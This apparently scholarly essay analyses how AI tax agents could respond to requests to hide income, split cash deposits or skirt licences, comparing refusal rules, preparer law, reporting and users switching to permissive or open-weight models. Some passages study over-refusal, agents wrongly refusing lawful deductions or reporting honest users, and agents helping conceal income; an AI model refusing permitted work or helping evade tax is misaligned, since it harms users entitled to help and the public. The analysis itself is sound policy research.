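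Some regulations are easier to enforce than tax law. American banks already have to add up each customer's cash deposits over a day, and software can easily find a run of deposits just below $10,000. Unlicensed hairdressers have to advertise to attract customers, so a regulator could cheaply look for them by comparing online booking pages with its register of licences. An inspector would then have to visit the salon, but there are far fewer salons than taxpayers.

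The state is weakest where only the taxpayer knows the truth. This includes cash sales to the public, direct payments from private clients and business costs nobody else can confirm, such as how many of a car's miles were for work. AI can help a tax authority guess who is lying about these, but the authority still has to prove each case, often over a few hundred dollars. The state could see the illustrator's $2,400 if banks reported what flowed into her account, which is the plan Congress rejected in 2021. Without that reporting, whether she pays depends largely on her honesty and on what her AI agent will do.

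## Is refusal paternalistic, or too deferential to the state?

If AI agents are willing to hide income that only the taxpayer knows about, most states will struggle to tax it. According to Premise 5, this loss justifies agents in refusing to hide it. Critics can accept the forecast and still object that an agent that refuses treats the illustrator like a child or sides with the government against her.

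### For the user's own good

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a standard definition of paternalism in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. One person treats another paternalistically when, by acting or failing to act, they interfere with the other's liberty or autonomy without consent, and do so only because they believe it will do the other good.

An agent that refuses to leave the illustrator's $2,400 off her return doesn't meet the last condition for paternalism, because it refuses for the sake of the public. Its refusal might not interfere with her liberty either. Dworkin describes a father who doesn't trust one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. Dworkin sees no interference with the child's liberty, because the child had no legal claim to the money. The illustrator likewise has no claim to anyone's help with a false return, and she can still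 type the figures herself. The agent would be paternalistic if it secretly added the payments to her return to save her from a penalty. Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, among the clear cases of interference.

Part of her tax bill is itself paternalistic, though. Dworkin's opening example of paternalism is a government that makes people contribute to a pension. At current US rates, about $340 of the illustrator's $600 would be self-employment tax, most of which goes to Social Security. If Social Security existed only to make her save, an agent that insisted she pay would be enforcing paternalism. But today's contributions fund most of today's pensions, so other people lose when she doesn't pay. Her own pension may also shrink, since it depends on the earnings she declares. The agent can tell her that without being paternalistic, because the decision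 is still hers.

The paternalism objection is much stronger for some licences than for others. Dworkin calls paternalism "impure" when the state restricts one group to protect another that would willingly take the risk. A licence requirement for hairdressers restricts the hairdresser to protect her clients, who may know she is unlicensed and want the haircut anyway. If an agent refuses to take her bookings in order to protect those clients, it is being paternalistic towards them. A ban on online gambling that exists only to protect gamblers is "pure" paternalism, because it restricts the same people it protects.

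Each loss here falls on an adult who accepted the risk, so adding up a million cases doesn't answer the objection that refusal is paternalistic. Adding up the harm does answer that objection for an electrician's licence, because faulty wiring can start fires that hurt neighbours who never accepted the risk.

*Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, to include interfering with how someone makes a decision, but the interference must still be for that person's own good. Refusing to hide income is therefore not paternalistic on this definition either. People who call it paternalistic may be objecting that a company has replaced their judgement with its own. Human accountants also refuse to file false returns, and few clients feel insulted. But thousands of accountants each decide separately, whereas a handful of developers decide for hundreds of millions of users.

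This complaint is hard to dismiss, but it applies to some refusals more than others. A developer that makes its agent refuse to file false returns is applying a rule that a legislature made. But if the agent also refused to claim the illustrator's arguable home-office deduction because the developer disapproved of tax avoidance, the developer would be imposing its own opinion on her.

### Refusing without a duty to obey

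The illustrator might answer that the legislature has no moral authority over her. Political obligation is the moral duty to obey the law because it is the law. Philosophers call this duty content-independent because it is supposed to hold whatever a particular law requires (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Obligation*, 2007). It matters most for laws against harmless acts because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, nothing else could make it morally wrong to break them. The shopkeeper who splits a deposit of honest takings is doing something close to harmless.

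Many philosophers doubt that the duty exists. Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that it conflicts with everyone's duty to decide for themselves, except in a direct democracy where every citizen has agreed to every law. His argument seems to rule out promises too, so even other sceptics think it fails. Fives, in *Authority Plurality and Anarchist Scepticism*, calls A. John Simmons perhaps the most important voice in this tradition. Simmons argues more cautiously than Wolff. He examined the main grounds philosophers have offered for the duty, including consent, gratitude and fair play, and found that none binds most citizens. His *Obligation, political* (2019) describes sceptics who reach this conclusion even about just or decent states.

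Michael Huemer's *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) opens with an example about tax. A villager catches vandals, locks them in a basement and then demands payment from the neighbours, threatening to lock up anyone who refuses. Most people would call this kidnapping and extortion. Huemer sees no good reason to judge a government by a different standard.

Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how authority could be legitimate. He argued that a rule has authority over people if following it would make them act more in line with the reasons they already have than using their own judgement would. The rule then replaces some of those reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Tax fits this account well, because nobody can work out alone what share of the cost of roads and courts they should bear, and if everyone tried, the shares probably wouldn't add up to the total. But Raz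 also denied that people have a general duty to obey the law. He thought the law's authority varied from person to person, so that an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's rules on the safety of drugs. A skilled hairdresser could say the same about a licence. Simmons could add that even if people would act better by following a rule, it doesn't follow that anyone has a right to impose it on them.

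The argument for refusing to hide income rests on the harm that follows when a state can't raise revenue, so it doesn't require this duty. Sceptics about political obligation still think murder is wrong, but not because a statute forbids it. They can likewise condemn an agent that falsifies a million tax returns because of the harm it does. Plato's *Crito*, the first philosophical discussion of the subject, already separates the duty to obey from the harm of disobedience. Socrates, awaiting execution, argues that he has agreed to obey the laws of Athens and owes them gratitude. He also imagines the laws asking whether a city can survive if private individuals set aside the verdicts of its courts, a concern that applies even to someone who has agreed to nothing.

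Huemer would not accept this reply, because he thinks people could eventually live better without any state. If he is right, losing state capacity might do no harm. But people can doubt the duty to obey without sharing his prediction about life without government.

Giving up the duty to obey also narrows the argument to laws whose widespread violation causes harm. To justify refusing every illegal request alike, an agent would need a content-independent duty to obey the law, which not even Raz defended.

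### Honest money and the power to seize it

Enforcement of the structuring law gave Americans good reason to distrust how their government used a reporting rule. Under civil forfeiture, the government can take property connected with a crime without charging its owner. According to data obtained by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represented some of the owners, the IRS seized more than $242 million in over 2,500 cases of suspected structuring between 2005 and 2012.

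Jeffrey Hirsch spent three years trying to recover $446,000 that the IRS had seized from his family's business. Andrew Clyde, a gun shop owner, had $950,000 seized, spent about $100,000 on lawyers and still gave up $50,000, according to The Daily Signal's *A Promising Proposal to Stop Wrongful Seizure of Assets*.

TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) shows that such cases were typical. Auditors drew a random sample of civil seizures from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 and could identify the source of the money in 278 investigations. In 252 of these, or 91 per cent, they found no sign of an illegal source or of any crime other than structuring and, in 21 cases, tax violations. The owners in the other 231 cases lost $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

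Investigators usually relied on the pattern of deposits to justify a seizure. They generally interviewed the owner later on the day of the seizure, before the owner knew the money had gone. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that anyone had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners pursued the case to a judge's ruling, and she won because the government had missed a deadline. Police forces and other agencies that helped with an investigation could ask for up to 80 per cent of the forfeited money, so they had a financial interest in easy cases.

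The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring unless the circumstances were exceptional. Investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. The IRS later wrote to former owners inviting them to petition for their money back. In *Update on the Joint IRS and DOJ Efforts to Return Seized Funds*, Cronan (2018) told Congress that the Justice Department had reviewed 256 of these petitions.

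In 2019 Congress wrote the restriction into law. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, the IRS may seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime. If the owner asks for a hearing, the IRS must normally return the money within 30 days unless a court finds probable cause. The restriction applies only to the IRS, and structuring money from a legal source is still a crime.

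This history weakens the case for refusing to help with honest structuring. An agent that refused would be upholding a rule that officials had used mostly against people whose money was clean. But refusal would have kept some of these owners out of trouble. A plain warning might have done so too, and would have left them the choice. Before drawing a conclusion, an agent could also ask why a customer makes several small deposits, which would improve on what investigators did.

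More structuring would not have ended the seizures, since it would have given investigators more accounts to seize. Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* attributes the policy change to bad publicity, while the Institute for Justice (2019) credits its own lawsuits. Either way, the remedy was public, though it came years too late for many of the owners.

### Can evasion restrain a greedy government?

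Some economists and philosophers fear the state's power to tax more than its weakness. In *The Power to Tax*, Brennan and Buchanan (1980) imagined a government that raises as much revenue as it can, which they called Leviathan. They meant it as a worst case that a constitution should guard against. Economists usually recommend taxing all kinds of income, because people then have less reason to rearrange their affairs to avoid tax. *Toward Authentic Tax Reform* (Buchanan, 2000), a chapter of the same book, warns that this broad tax base would also let Leviathan take more. The chapter says that economists who trust governments are like a dog owner who assumes that the dog will stay in the garden and concludes that a fence is a waste of money.

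Evasion narrows the tax base, so it might restrain Leviathan too. Suppose that people hide more income as the tax rate *t* rises, and declare only a share 1 − *t* of what they earn. The government then collects *t*(1 − *t*) of all income, which peaks at 25 per cent when the rate is 50 per cent. Now suppose AI agents double the share of income that people hide at each rate, so that they declare only 1 − 2*t*. A government that maximises revenue would halve its rate to 25 per cent and collect half as much, 12.5 per cent of income. Murray Rothbard went further in *Power and Market*, published by the Mises Institute, and suggested that evading an onerous and unjust tax might be moral as well as good for the economy.

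But evasion protects only people who can hide their income. A greedy government that lost revenue from illustrators and cafés could raise the tax on wages, which employers report. Brennan and Buchanan thought that people choosing a constitution would want protection from arbitrary discrimination in taxation, and a tax that falls on whoever can't hide income gives them little of that protection. They looked for it in public rules that limit how the government can treat everyone, and they discuss California's Proposition 13, by which voters limited property taxes in 1978.

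Evasion also restrains a government whatever it wants the money for. In the example, a government that needed 20 per cent of income for schools and hospitals could no longer raise it. Apolte (2007), in *Why Brennan and Buchanan are wrong (after all)*, concludes that their proposals don't solve an older dilemma, which is that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it. Evasion doesn't solve this dilemma either, because it weakens the courts and police that protect property.

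### When the government is the danger

The case for evasion is much stronger under a dictatorship. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that agents which rigorously follow an autocracy's laws could prevent acts of resistance, or help the government watch and report dissidents. They call this "rule by law", as opposed to the rule of law. They argue for aligning agents to law partly because laws passed in a republic have more legitimacy than any company's values, a reason that doesn't apply to a dictator's decrees.

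Victimless duties are especially useful to a dictator, because dissidents who have hurt nobody may still have broken one. In 2011 a court in Belarus sentenced Ales Bialiatski, who led the human rights group Viasna and later shared the 2022 Nobel Peace Prize, to four and a half years in prison for tax evasion. The authorities had refused to register Viasna, so Bialiatski kept its funds in bank accounts in Lithuania and Poland. Officials in both countries passed the account details to Belarus. An agent that refused to leave foreign accounts off any tax return would not have helped him.

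The argument from harm can distinguish Bialiatski from an ordinary Belarusian who hides rental income. Taxes in Belarus pay for nurses as well as secret police, and a dictator short of money will probably cut the clinics first, so mass evasion could hurt patients without making the regime less repressive. Hiding a human rights group's funds costs the public almost nothing and protects people from persecution. Unlike an agent designed to follow the law because it is the law, an agent that weighs harm could tell these two cases apart, provided somebody had decided which governments and which users to trust.

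People who object to a law can sometimes openly refuse to comply instead of evading it. Henry David Thoreau spent a night in a Massachusetts jail in 1846 because he would not pay a poll tax to a government that allowed slavery. An agent that won't file a false return could still work out what such an objector owes and leave him to withhold it. That is a reasonable answer when the penalty is as light as Thoreau's, but not for a conscientious objector in Minsk, who risks years in prison.

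Human officials can also restrain a dictator, for instance by deliberately losing the file when told to investigate a critic. O'Keefe and colleagues see a dictator's reliance on many imperfectly loyal people as a significant safeguard against tyranny. They propose law-following agents to keep some of that safeguard when software replaces officials. These agents would refuse an unlawful order to investigate a critic, but a dictator who controls the legislature can make the order lawful.

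### Laws that nobody expected to enforce in full

Even in a democracy, legislators seldom expect everyone to obey every law all the time. Participants at a workshop described by O'Keefe and colleagues compared law-following AI to perfect enforcement, in which every breach has consequences. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. The participants discussed what would happen if machines monitored compliance with the European Union's data protection law across the whole internet. Rules that authorities rarely enforce would start to matter, even where legislators never meant anyone to apply them so aggressively.

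In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay and colleagues showed how much automated enforcement depends on the programmer. They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue speeding tickets from the data. Although the programmers all had the same speeds and limits, they had different ideas of how strict the law was meant to be. Some of their programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every moment at which the sensor showed the car above the limit.

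Tax law contains similar slack. Most American states charge a "use tax" on goods that residents buy from sellers who did not collect sales tax. Few shoppers have ever declared it, and states have made little effort to collect it from them. An agent that read every receipt would find that its user owed perhaps $8 on a $100 lamp from another state. If it refused to file a return that left out the $8, it would be enforcing the tax more strictly than the state does.

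But an agent that declines to help isn't enforcing the law. It doesn't fine its user or report her to anyone, and she can still fill in the form herself. This difference will matter less as people come to depend on agents. Someone whose agent has kept her accounts for ten years may have no practical way to file without it.

Slack in tax law also costs honest people money. To raise $20 from every $100 of profit, a government needs a 20 per cent tax if businesses declare everything, and a 25 per cent tax if they hide a fifth of their profits. An honest café then pays an extra $5 on every $100 of profit to make up for the tax its competitors evade. Better compliance would let the government lower the rate, though Brennan and Buchanan would expect it to keep the rate and spend the money.

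O'Keefe and colleagues think that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. For example, large shops in England and Wales opened on Sundays for years in breach of the Shops Act 1950, a victimless offence, and Parliament legalised most Sunday opening in 1994. The shops broke the law openly, so politicians could see that customers wanted them to open. Legislators get no such evidence from hidden income. Strict enforcement can also change a law. Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get bad laws repealed than to enforce them strictly. If a million shoppers each had to pay $8 in use tax on a lamp, some legislators would probably reconsider the tax.

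That works less well when a bad law burdens people with little political influence. Migrant hairdressers who can't vote, for example, won't get a licensing law repealed by obeying it. Agents that refuse to help anyone break such laws would do damage that the political process might never repair.

### One rule for people who can pay

Refusals may also affect small evaders more than large ones. Someone who hides $60,000 of tax can afford an accountant who asks no questions, but someone who hides $600 can't. If agents refuse to help, small evaders would have to pay while large ones could keep evading, as the richest Scandinavian households did with the help of offshore advisers. This seems unfair, especially if an agent lectures a cleaner about a few cash jobs.

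Permissive agents would not make taxation fairer, however. Suppose everyone's tax rate is 25 per cent and agents help anyone who asks. A cleaner who hides $2,000 of cash saves $500, while a landlord who hides $200,000 of rent saves $50,000. A nurse whose hospital reports every dollar of her wages saves nothing, and she bears part of the cost when the state replaces the missing $50,500. The remedy for evasion by the rich is to audit them more, and those audits also bring in the most money.

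Human advisers may not remain a way around refusals for long, either. Many accountants will use the same AI agents to do the detailed work. If the agents refuse to make false records consistent, a dishonest adviser will have to do it by hand, hire staff who might talk, or run an open-weight model. Rich evaders would also have to pay more for help, though they could still afford it.

The inequality is more serious when agents refuse lawful requests. Suppose that 10 million people ask an agent to claim a legitimate deduction worth $300, and it wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them. If a tenth of those 200,000 people then pay an accountant to claim it, the other 180,000 lose $54 million in total. Models tend to refuse even well-justified requests to break rules, which suggests that such errors could be common wherever a lawful request looks suspicious.

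The errors might also depend on the user's sex or nationality. The workshop proceedings give the example of an agent that learns that men commit more violent crimes than women, and then refuses a man something it would do for a woman. A tax agent could similarly learn to refuse more requests from people who run nail salons or write in broken English. Under laws against indirect discrimination, a developer could be liable for this even if nobody intended it.

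Law-following agents could make access to lawful tax planning less unequal. An agent that finds every deduction its user is entitled to would give the cleaner some of the help that rich people already pay for, and it could do so while refusing to hide her cash.

### Would the state watch people less?

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that law-following agents could increase people's freedom. If the state can trust agents to obey the law, it needs fewer investigators and has less reason to search people's private affairs. Officials would also have fewer chances to misuse what they find. The money saved could go to other public purposes or back to taxpayers.

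For tax, this depends on what users tell their agents, because even an agent that always follows the law can't declare the $2,400 if the illustrator never mentions it. The tax authority would still need audits and reports from third parties, although it might need fewer of them for the many people who let an agent read their bank statements.

States also have a poor record of giving up surveillance they no longer need. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from the early 1970s and would be about $80,000 today if it had risen with prices. Because it stayed the same, the rule gradually came to cover transactions that are much more ordinary, and banks now file more than 20 million of these reports a year. The US Treasury has only recently talked of raising the threshold. Similarly, violent crime in the United States fell by about half between 1991 and 2014, while the number of people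 in state and federal prisons nearly doubled. Imprisonment may have caused some of the fall in crime, but the state plainly did not pull back quickly in response to a large improvement in behaviour.

Tax enforcement shrank when the IRS lost a third of its examination and collection staff, but the reason wasn't that Americans had become more honest. The amount of enforcement seems to depend on budgets and politics at least as much as on compliance, so better compliance can't guarantee less enforcement.

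Customs authorities offer one precedent for rewarding compliance. In the European Union, a company can apply to become an "authorised economic operator". Customs officials examine its records and security and, if satisfied, inspect fewer of its shipments. A tax authority could similarly audit fewer returns prepared by agents that had passed a test. But the company gets fewer inspections only because it has let customs officials examine closely how it works.

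Checking agents could require even more monitoring. O'Keefe and colleagues consider digital identities that would show whether an agent had passed such a test, and computer chips that would run only certified agents. If every return carried such an identity, the authority would know which agent had prepared it, and might want the agent's records as well. The chips would restrict what people can do on their own machines, including people who have never evaded tax. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that strict limits on who may possess AI agents could create other risks.

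Cheap evasion would strengthen the case for new surveillance, such as the bank reports that Congress rejected in 2021. Agents that refuse to help evaders would weaken that case, though they might not persuade a state to give up any powers it already has.

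## What rule should an agent follow?

A developer has to decide in advance how an agent will respond when someone wants help breaking the law in a way that harms nobody in particular. Three requests show how the possible rules differ. The illustrator wants to leave the $2,400 off her tax return. She also wants to deduct the cost of the room she works in, which would save her $300. American law allows this deduction only for space used exclusively for business, and she walks through the room to reach her bedroom, so a court could decide either way. A shopkeeper with $18,000 of honest cash takings wants to deposit half on Monday and half on Thursday so that the bank won't report it.

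| Rule | Omit $2,400 | Claim the doubtful deduction | Split the deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow the principal and leave enforcement to the state | Helps | Claims it | Plans the deposits |
| 2. Refuse every illegal act | Refuses | Unclear | Refuses |
| 3. Refuse knowing evasion, but help with arguable positions if the user discloses them | Refuses | Claims and discloses it | Refuses |
| 4. Explain the law, but don't carry out the evasion | Explains, but won't file | Explains the risk, then claims it | Explains, but plans nothing |
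| 5. Refuse where the harm would be serious if all agents behaved alike | Refuses | Depends on whether officials can check such claims | Probably refuses |

An agent that only follows its principal's instructions never has to interpret the law, and its developer imposes no views on anyone. It does little damage where an employer or bank reports the income, but it hides payments like the illustrator's for everyone who asks. It can also serve its principal badly, since the shopkeeper may not know that splitting deposits is a crime, and the agent would draw up the schedule without telling him.

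An agent that refuses every illegal act is easier to predict, and it leaves the choice of laws to legislatures. But this rule is too strict about trivial duties, such as the use tax on a lamp, and it doesn't settle uncertain cases like the illustrator's room well. Suppose a million people have a claim like hers and 40 per cent of them would win in court. If the agent refuses them all, the 400,000 with valid claims lose $120 million, while claiming for them all loses the state $180 million that the other 600,000 owe.

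The third rule addresses this by having the agent claim the deduction and tell the authority that the claim is doubtful, so that an official can check it. Its weakness is that it treats all duties alike. An agent following it refuses the shopkeeper as firmly as the illustrator, even though a missing report about legally earned money does the public little or no harm.

Explaining the law without carrying out the evasion keeps legal knowledge available to people who can't afford a lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech would let American law forbid agents to advise on lawbreaking. But sometimes an explanation is all the help an evader needs. Once an agent has told the illustrator which of her payments the IRS can't see, she can leave them out herself in seconds. The café owner would still have to rewrite months of records, so an explanation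 helps much less. The fourth rule therefore prevents the most evasion when carrying it out is the hard part.

Only the fifth rule lets an agent treat income tax and a hairdresser's licence differently. But it also requires the agent to make a forecast, which is hard to do well in the middle of a conversation.

### What the law expects of human helpers

Legislators have had decades to decide what accountants and banks should do with requests like these. In American law, a paid tax preparer can't simply obey the client, but doesn't have to be certain that a position is correct. PolicyRisk's *Understatement of Taxpayer's Liability by Tax Return Preparer* summarises section 6694 of the tax code, which lets the IRS fine preparers who understate a client's tax by taking a position they knew, or should have known, was weak. The position needs "substantial authority", or only a "reasonable basis"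 if the return discloses it.

The statute gives no percentages for these standards. A study guide, Open Exam Prep's *Tax Return Positions (Section 10.34)*, puts substantial authority at roughly a 40 per cent chance of success and a reasonable basis at roughly 20 per cent. If the illustrator's claim to the room had a 45 per cent chance, a preparer could enter it without comment. At 25 per cent the preparer would have to disclose it, and at 10 per cent would have to leave it out. These percentages don't apply to the $2,400, because nobody doubts that it is income. A preparer who wilfully helps to leave it out commits a crime with a maximum sentence of three years in prison.

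Lawyers, accountants and other professionals who represent taxpayers before the IRS must also follow the rules in Circular 230. One of them, quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*, forbids written advice that takes into account the possibility that nobody will audit the return. Without this rule the percentages would mean very little. If the chance of an audit is 1 per cent, a claim with only a 10 per cent chance in court will still survive 99.1 per cent of the time.

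Banks, by contrast, must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury, including suspected structuring, as well as large cash transactions. A bank can accept the shopkeeper's two deposits, but if it suspects he split them to avoid the cash report, it must report him without telling him.

Under Britain's Criminal Finances Act 2017, a company commits an offence if a taxpayer criminally evades tax, someone acting for the company criminally helps, and the company had no reasonable procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to show that any director knew. The fine is unlimited, but HMRC brought its first charge for the offence only in 2025, eight years after it took effect.

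### How these rules apply to AI in 2026

About 26 per cent of people in an Adobe poll were using AI to file their 2025 tax returns, up from 11 per cent a year earlier, according to CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?*. Some may only have asked a chatbot a question or two, but millions of Americans probably now get tax help from a system that the rules for human helpers don't mention.

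A company that sells an AI agent might count as a tax return preparer. The regulation published by the IRS (2011), which was still the source of the definition in late 2025, covers "any person" who prepares a return for pay, with or without professional qualifications. In tax law, "person" includes companies. The regulation treats advice about an entry as preparing that entry. It also covers someone who supplies so much information and advice that filling in the form becomes largely mechanical. An agent that decides what goes on the return seems to do at least that much.

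But the regulation doesn't count anyone who helps without payment as a preparer, which probably excludes a free chatbot. It also excludes an adviser who doesn't sign the return and advises only on entries totalling less than $10,000 of income or deductions. That is sensible for an accountant who answers a few dozen such questions a year. But if an AI agent advised ten million people on $2,400 of income each, it would help them hide $24 billion, and no single entry would be large enough to count.

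Circular 230 has a wider gap. Its rules bind only qualified professionals, because preparing returns, even for pay, is not "practice" before the IRS, as the IRS's *Drawing the Line* (2026) explains. In June 2026 the IRS told those professionals that their existing duties apply when they use AI. They have to check its output, and final decisions "must always rest with qualified professionals", according to the bulletin quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*. An accountant who lets an agent drop a client's income is therefore answerable. The bulletin doesn't apply when the illustrator uses an agent at home without an accountant.

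The developer would seldom be criminally liable either. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* concludes that prosecutors generally can't convict a company as an accomplice just because it knew some customers were committing crimes; they have to show that it meant to help. The article compares Backpage, a classified-advertising site, with FedEx. Backpage staff edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators, and courts convicted several of its executives. FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A developer whose general-purpose agent sometimes hides income looks more like FedEx, but one that trained its agent to keep declared profits just high enough to avoid an audit, and advertised the fact,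 would look more like Backpage.

The British offence requires someone acting for the company to commit a crime, which an AI agent can't do because it isn't a legal person. If an accounting firm's agent hid a client's sales and no employee knew, the firm would probably escape liability. Parliament could close this gap by treating an agent's acts as those of someone working for the company. The rest of the offence suits AI rather well, because it requires only reasonable procedures, and no developer can promise that a model will refuse every time. A developer could defend itself by showing that it had tested the agent on requests to hide income and fixed the failures it found.

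Only the bank's duty works for AI without change, since it depends on the deposits and not on who planned them. The taxpayer also remains liable. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* points out that a business can face penalties for its AI tax provider's mistakes.

### When the law is unclear

The rule for human preparers is close to the third rule, and an agent could follow it only if it could tell a 45 per cent claim from a 15 per cent one. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) argues that a tax assistant should recognise when it is too uncertain to give guidance, and should show its steps so that taxpayers and auditors can check them. It proposes combining a language model with symbolic reasoning tools, which apply formal rules. This combination should catch an agent that misapplies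 a threshold, but it helps less with deciding whether walking through a room to reach a bedroom is personal use.

An agent could decide what the law requires from its own reading, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might then act on radically unorthodox conclusions. If it predicts what a court would decide, it stays closer to what human judges think. But some questions rarely reach a court. Few people will hire a lawyer over $300, so the agent may have little to base a prediction on for small deductions.

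A mistaken estimate also does more damage when a model makes it. An accountant who gives a claim a 45 per cent chance of being upheld when the true figure is 15 misleads a few dozen clients, but a popular agent could make the same mistake about a $300 deduction on a million returns. Agents therefore have good reason to disclose more readily than the law requires of people. If all million returns carry the same note, the IRS can examine a handful and take one to court to learn whether the deduction is allowed on the rest. It would have to act quickly, because it normally has only three years to reassess a return.

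Users may not want their agents to disclose. The Tax Adviser, an American accountants' journal, says that taxpayers often strongly prefer not to disclose unsettled issues, because disclosure draws the IRS's attention. An agent that discloses may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless all agents are required to disclose.

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that quick rulings also carry a risk, because if all agents follow the courts, one trial judge with eccentric views could change how every agent behaves. They suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

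Agents also have to work out whose law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the locations of the servers, the developer and the user. This is usually simpler for tax, because it depends on which country may be owed the money. A German trader who uses an American agent still has to charge German VAT on sales to German customers.

The facts are often less clear than the law. American practitioners may generally rely on what a client tells them, but they must ask when something looks wrong or incomplete. An agent could do the same. If it sees $2,400 of unexplained payments in the illustrator's bank statements, it should ask what they were and accept a plausible answer, such as a repaid loan. If she says they were fees but wants them left out, it should refuse.

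### Judging a million cases from inside one conversation

An agent talking to the illustrator can't see what other agents are doing, but the fifth rule doesn't require it to. The rule is about what would happen if every agent gave the same answer, which depends on the duty. Someone applying the rule has to estimate how many people could make the same request, how much each breach would harm others, and how far the state could absorb the loss or discover the breaches in some other way.

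If ten million people withheld the tax on income like the illustrator's, the total would be $6 billion, which is serious on any reasonable view. If they each withheld the $8 use tax on a lamp, the total would be $80 million, spread over dozens of states. Bookings for an unlicensed hairdresser do little harm, and regulators can find her without the agent's help.

The shopkeeper's request is the hardest to classify. Structuring on a large scale would make the reports less useful and help money launderers, but banks can spot the pattern themselves, so the state isn't relying on the agent to catch it. The harm is probably large enough that the agent should decline to plan the deposits, but it doesn't justify treating him as a suspect. A plain warning that splitting deposits is a crime would help him more than a bare refusal.

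These estimates are the same in every conversation, so the developer can make them once and publish a list of the duties that pass the test. For duties on the list, the agent would follow the third rule, so it would refuse to hide the $2,400 and would claim the room if the case was good enough, with a disclosure where needed. For other victimless duties, it would explain the law and let the user decide. This arrangement uses the fifth rule to choose the duties and the third to apply them, and it is better than either rule alone. Users could find out beforehand what the agent will do, critics could dispute the developer's figures, and users would find it harder to persuade the agent that one more omission won't matter.

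The developer would have to keep the list up to date as thresholds and reporting rules change. A list of duties also cannot by itself provide the exception needed for governments that use tax law to persecute their critics.

A small developer has to count everyone who might come to it, not only its current users. It might object that this is unfair, because with a thousand users like the illustrator, its agent could cost the public at most $600,000. But if the large developers refuse, the people they turn away will look for an agent that will help them, and the small developer will soon have more than a thousand users. Courts may face a similar problem about what to count. O'Keefe suggests that the law might need a doctrine for when to treat many copies of a model as identical actors. A court that used one could consider the $6 billion total instead of ten million separate $600 claims.

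### Declining and reporting

An agent that refuses to hide income could also report the request to the tax authority. Rules for human advisers differ. An American tax practitioner who discovers that a client has left out income must tell the client about the omission and its consequences, but has no duty to tell the IRS. British accountants must report suspected money laundering, which includes keeping the proceeds of tax evasion, unless they learned of it in legally privileged circumstances.

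Tax preparers in the United States also face civil and criminal penalties for disclosing clients' tax information without authorization. Morris, Manning & Martin's *When Is Consent Enough?* explains that these rules extend to firms that provide software and support services for preparing returns. The regulations allow a preparer to report a possible crime to the authorities but don't require it, so a company that passed on the illustrator's request would not necessarily break them.

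There are good reasons not to choose a rule that makes agents report suspected evasion. Suppose that 40 million people use an agent for their taxes and a million of them ask it to hide income. If the agent recognises 90 per cent of these requests and wrongly suspects 1 per cent of the 39 million honest users, it will send in 900,000 correct reports and 390,000 false ones. At its 2025 rate of about 307,000 audits of individuals a year, the IRS could look into fewer than a quarter of these reports. A false report could also lead to an investigation of an honest user, while a mistaken refusal would only annoy them and waste some of their time.

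Reporting would also make people careful about what they tell their agents. The tax system benefits when the illustrator asks about leaving out $2,400, learns why she can't and then declares it. If she expected the agent to report her, she would probably never mention the payments, and the agent would lose the chance to change her mind. Honest users with messy records would hold things back too, and agents would correct fewer of their mistakes.

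The case for reporting is stronger when a request reveals identifiable victims, as when a user asks for 300 refund claims in stolen names. Even then, a person at the company should read the conversation before anyone contacts the police. If the request is an ordinary one to hide income, the agent only needs to decline.

### When users go elsewhere

Refusal prevents evasion only if the people refused don't get the same help from another source. Suppose that people make 10 million requests for help with evasion in a year and that 80 per cent of them reach agents that refuse. If 30 per cent of the people refused then switch to a permissive agent or an open-weight model, 2.4 million of the 8 million refusals achieve nothing. Refusal prevents the other 5.6 million. In general, if a share *c* of requests reaches refusing agents and a share *s* of those refused switch, the share prevented is

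*c*(1 − *s*)

| Requests that reach refusing agents | Refused users who switch | Requests prevented, out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 7.2 million |
| 95% | 30% | 6.65 million |
| 80% | 30% | 5.6 million |
| 50% | 30% | 3.5 million |
| 80% | 70% | 2.4 million |

At $600 a request, preventing 5.6 million requests saves the public $3.36 billion and leaves $2.64 billion unpaid. The table also shows that making it harder to switch can achieve more than persuading the last few developers to refuse. But refusal by more developers also discourages switching, because people switch less when permissive agents are rare and awkward to use. *AI Agents and the Law* notes that someone who wants a model without safety training often has to run it on a personal machine, which takes suitable hardware and some technical skill. Few people will go to that trouble to save $30 of tax, but many might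 to save $3,000, so refusal should work best against small evasion.

The calculation assumes that everyone who doesn't switch gives up. That is too optimistic for the illustrator, who can delete the line herself or start a new conversation without mentioning the payments. If half of the 5.6 million did either, refusal would prevent only 2.8 million cases. The café owner would find it harder to get around a refusal, because an agent can't make her false books consistent unless it knows what it is hiding.

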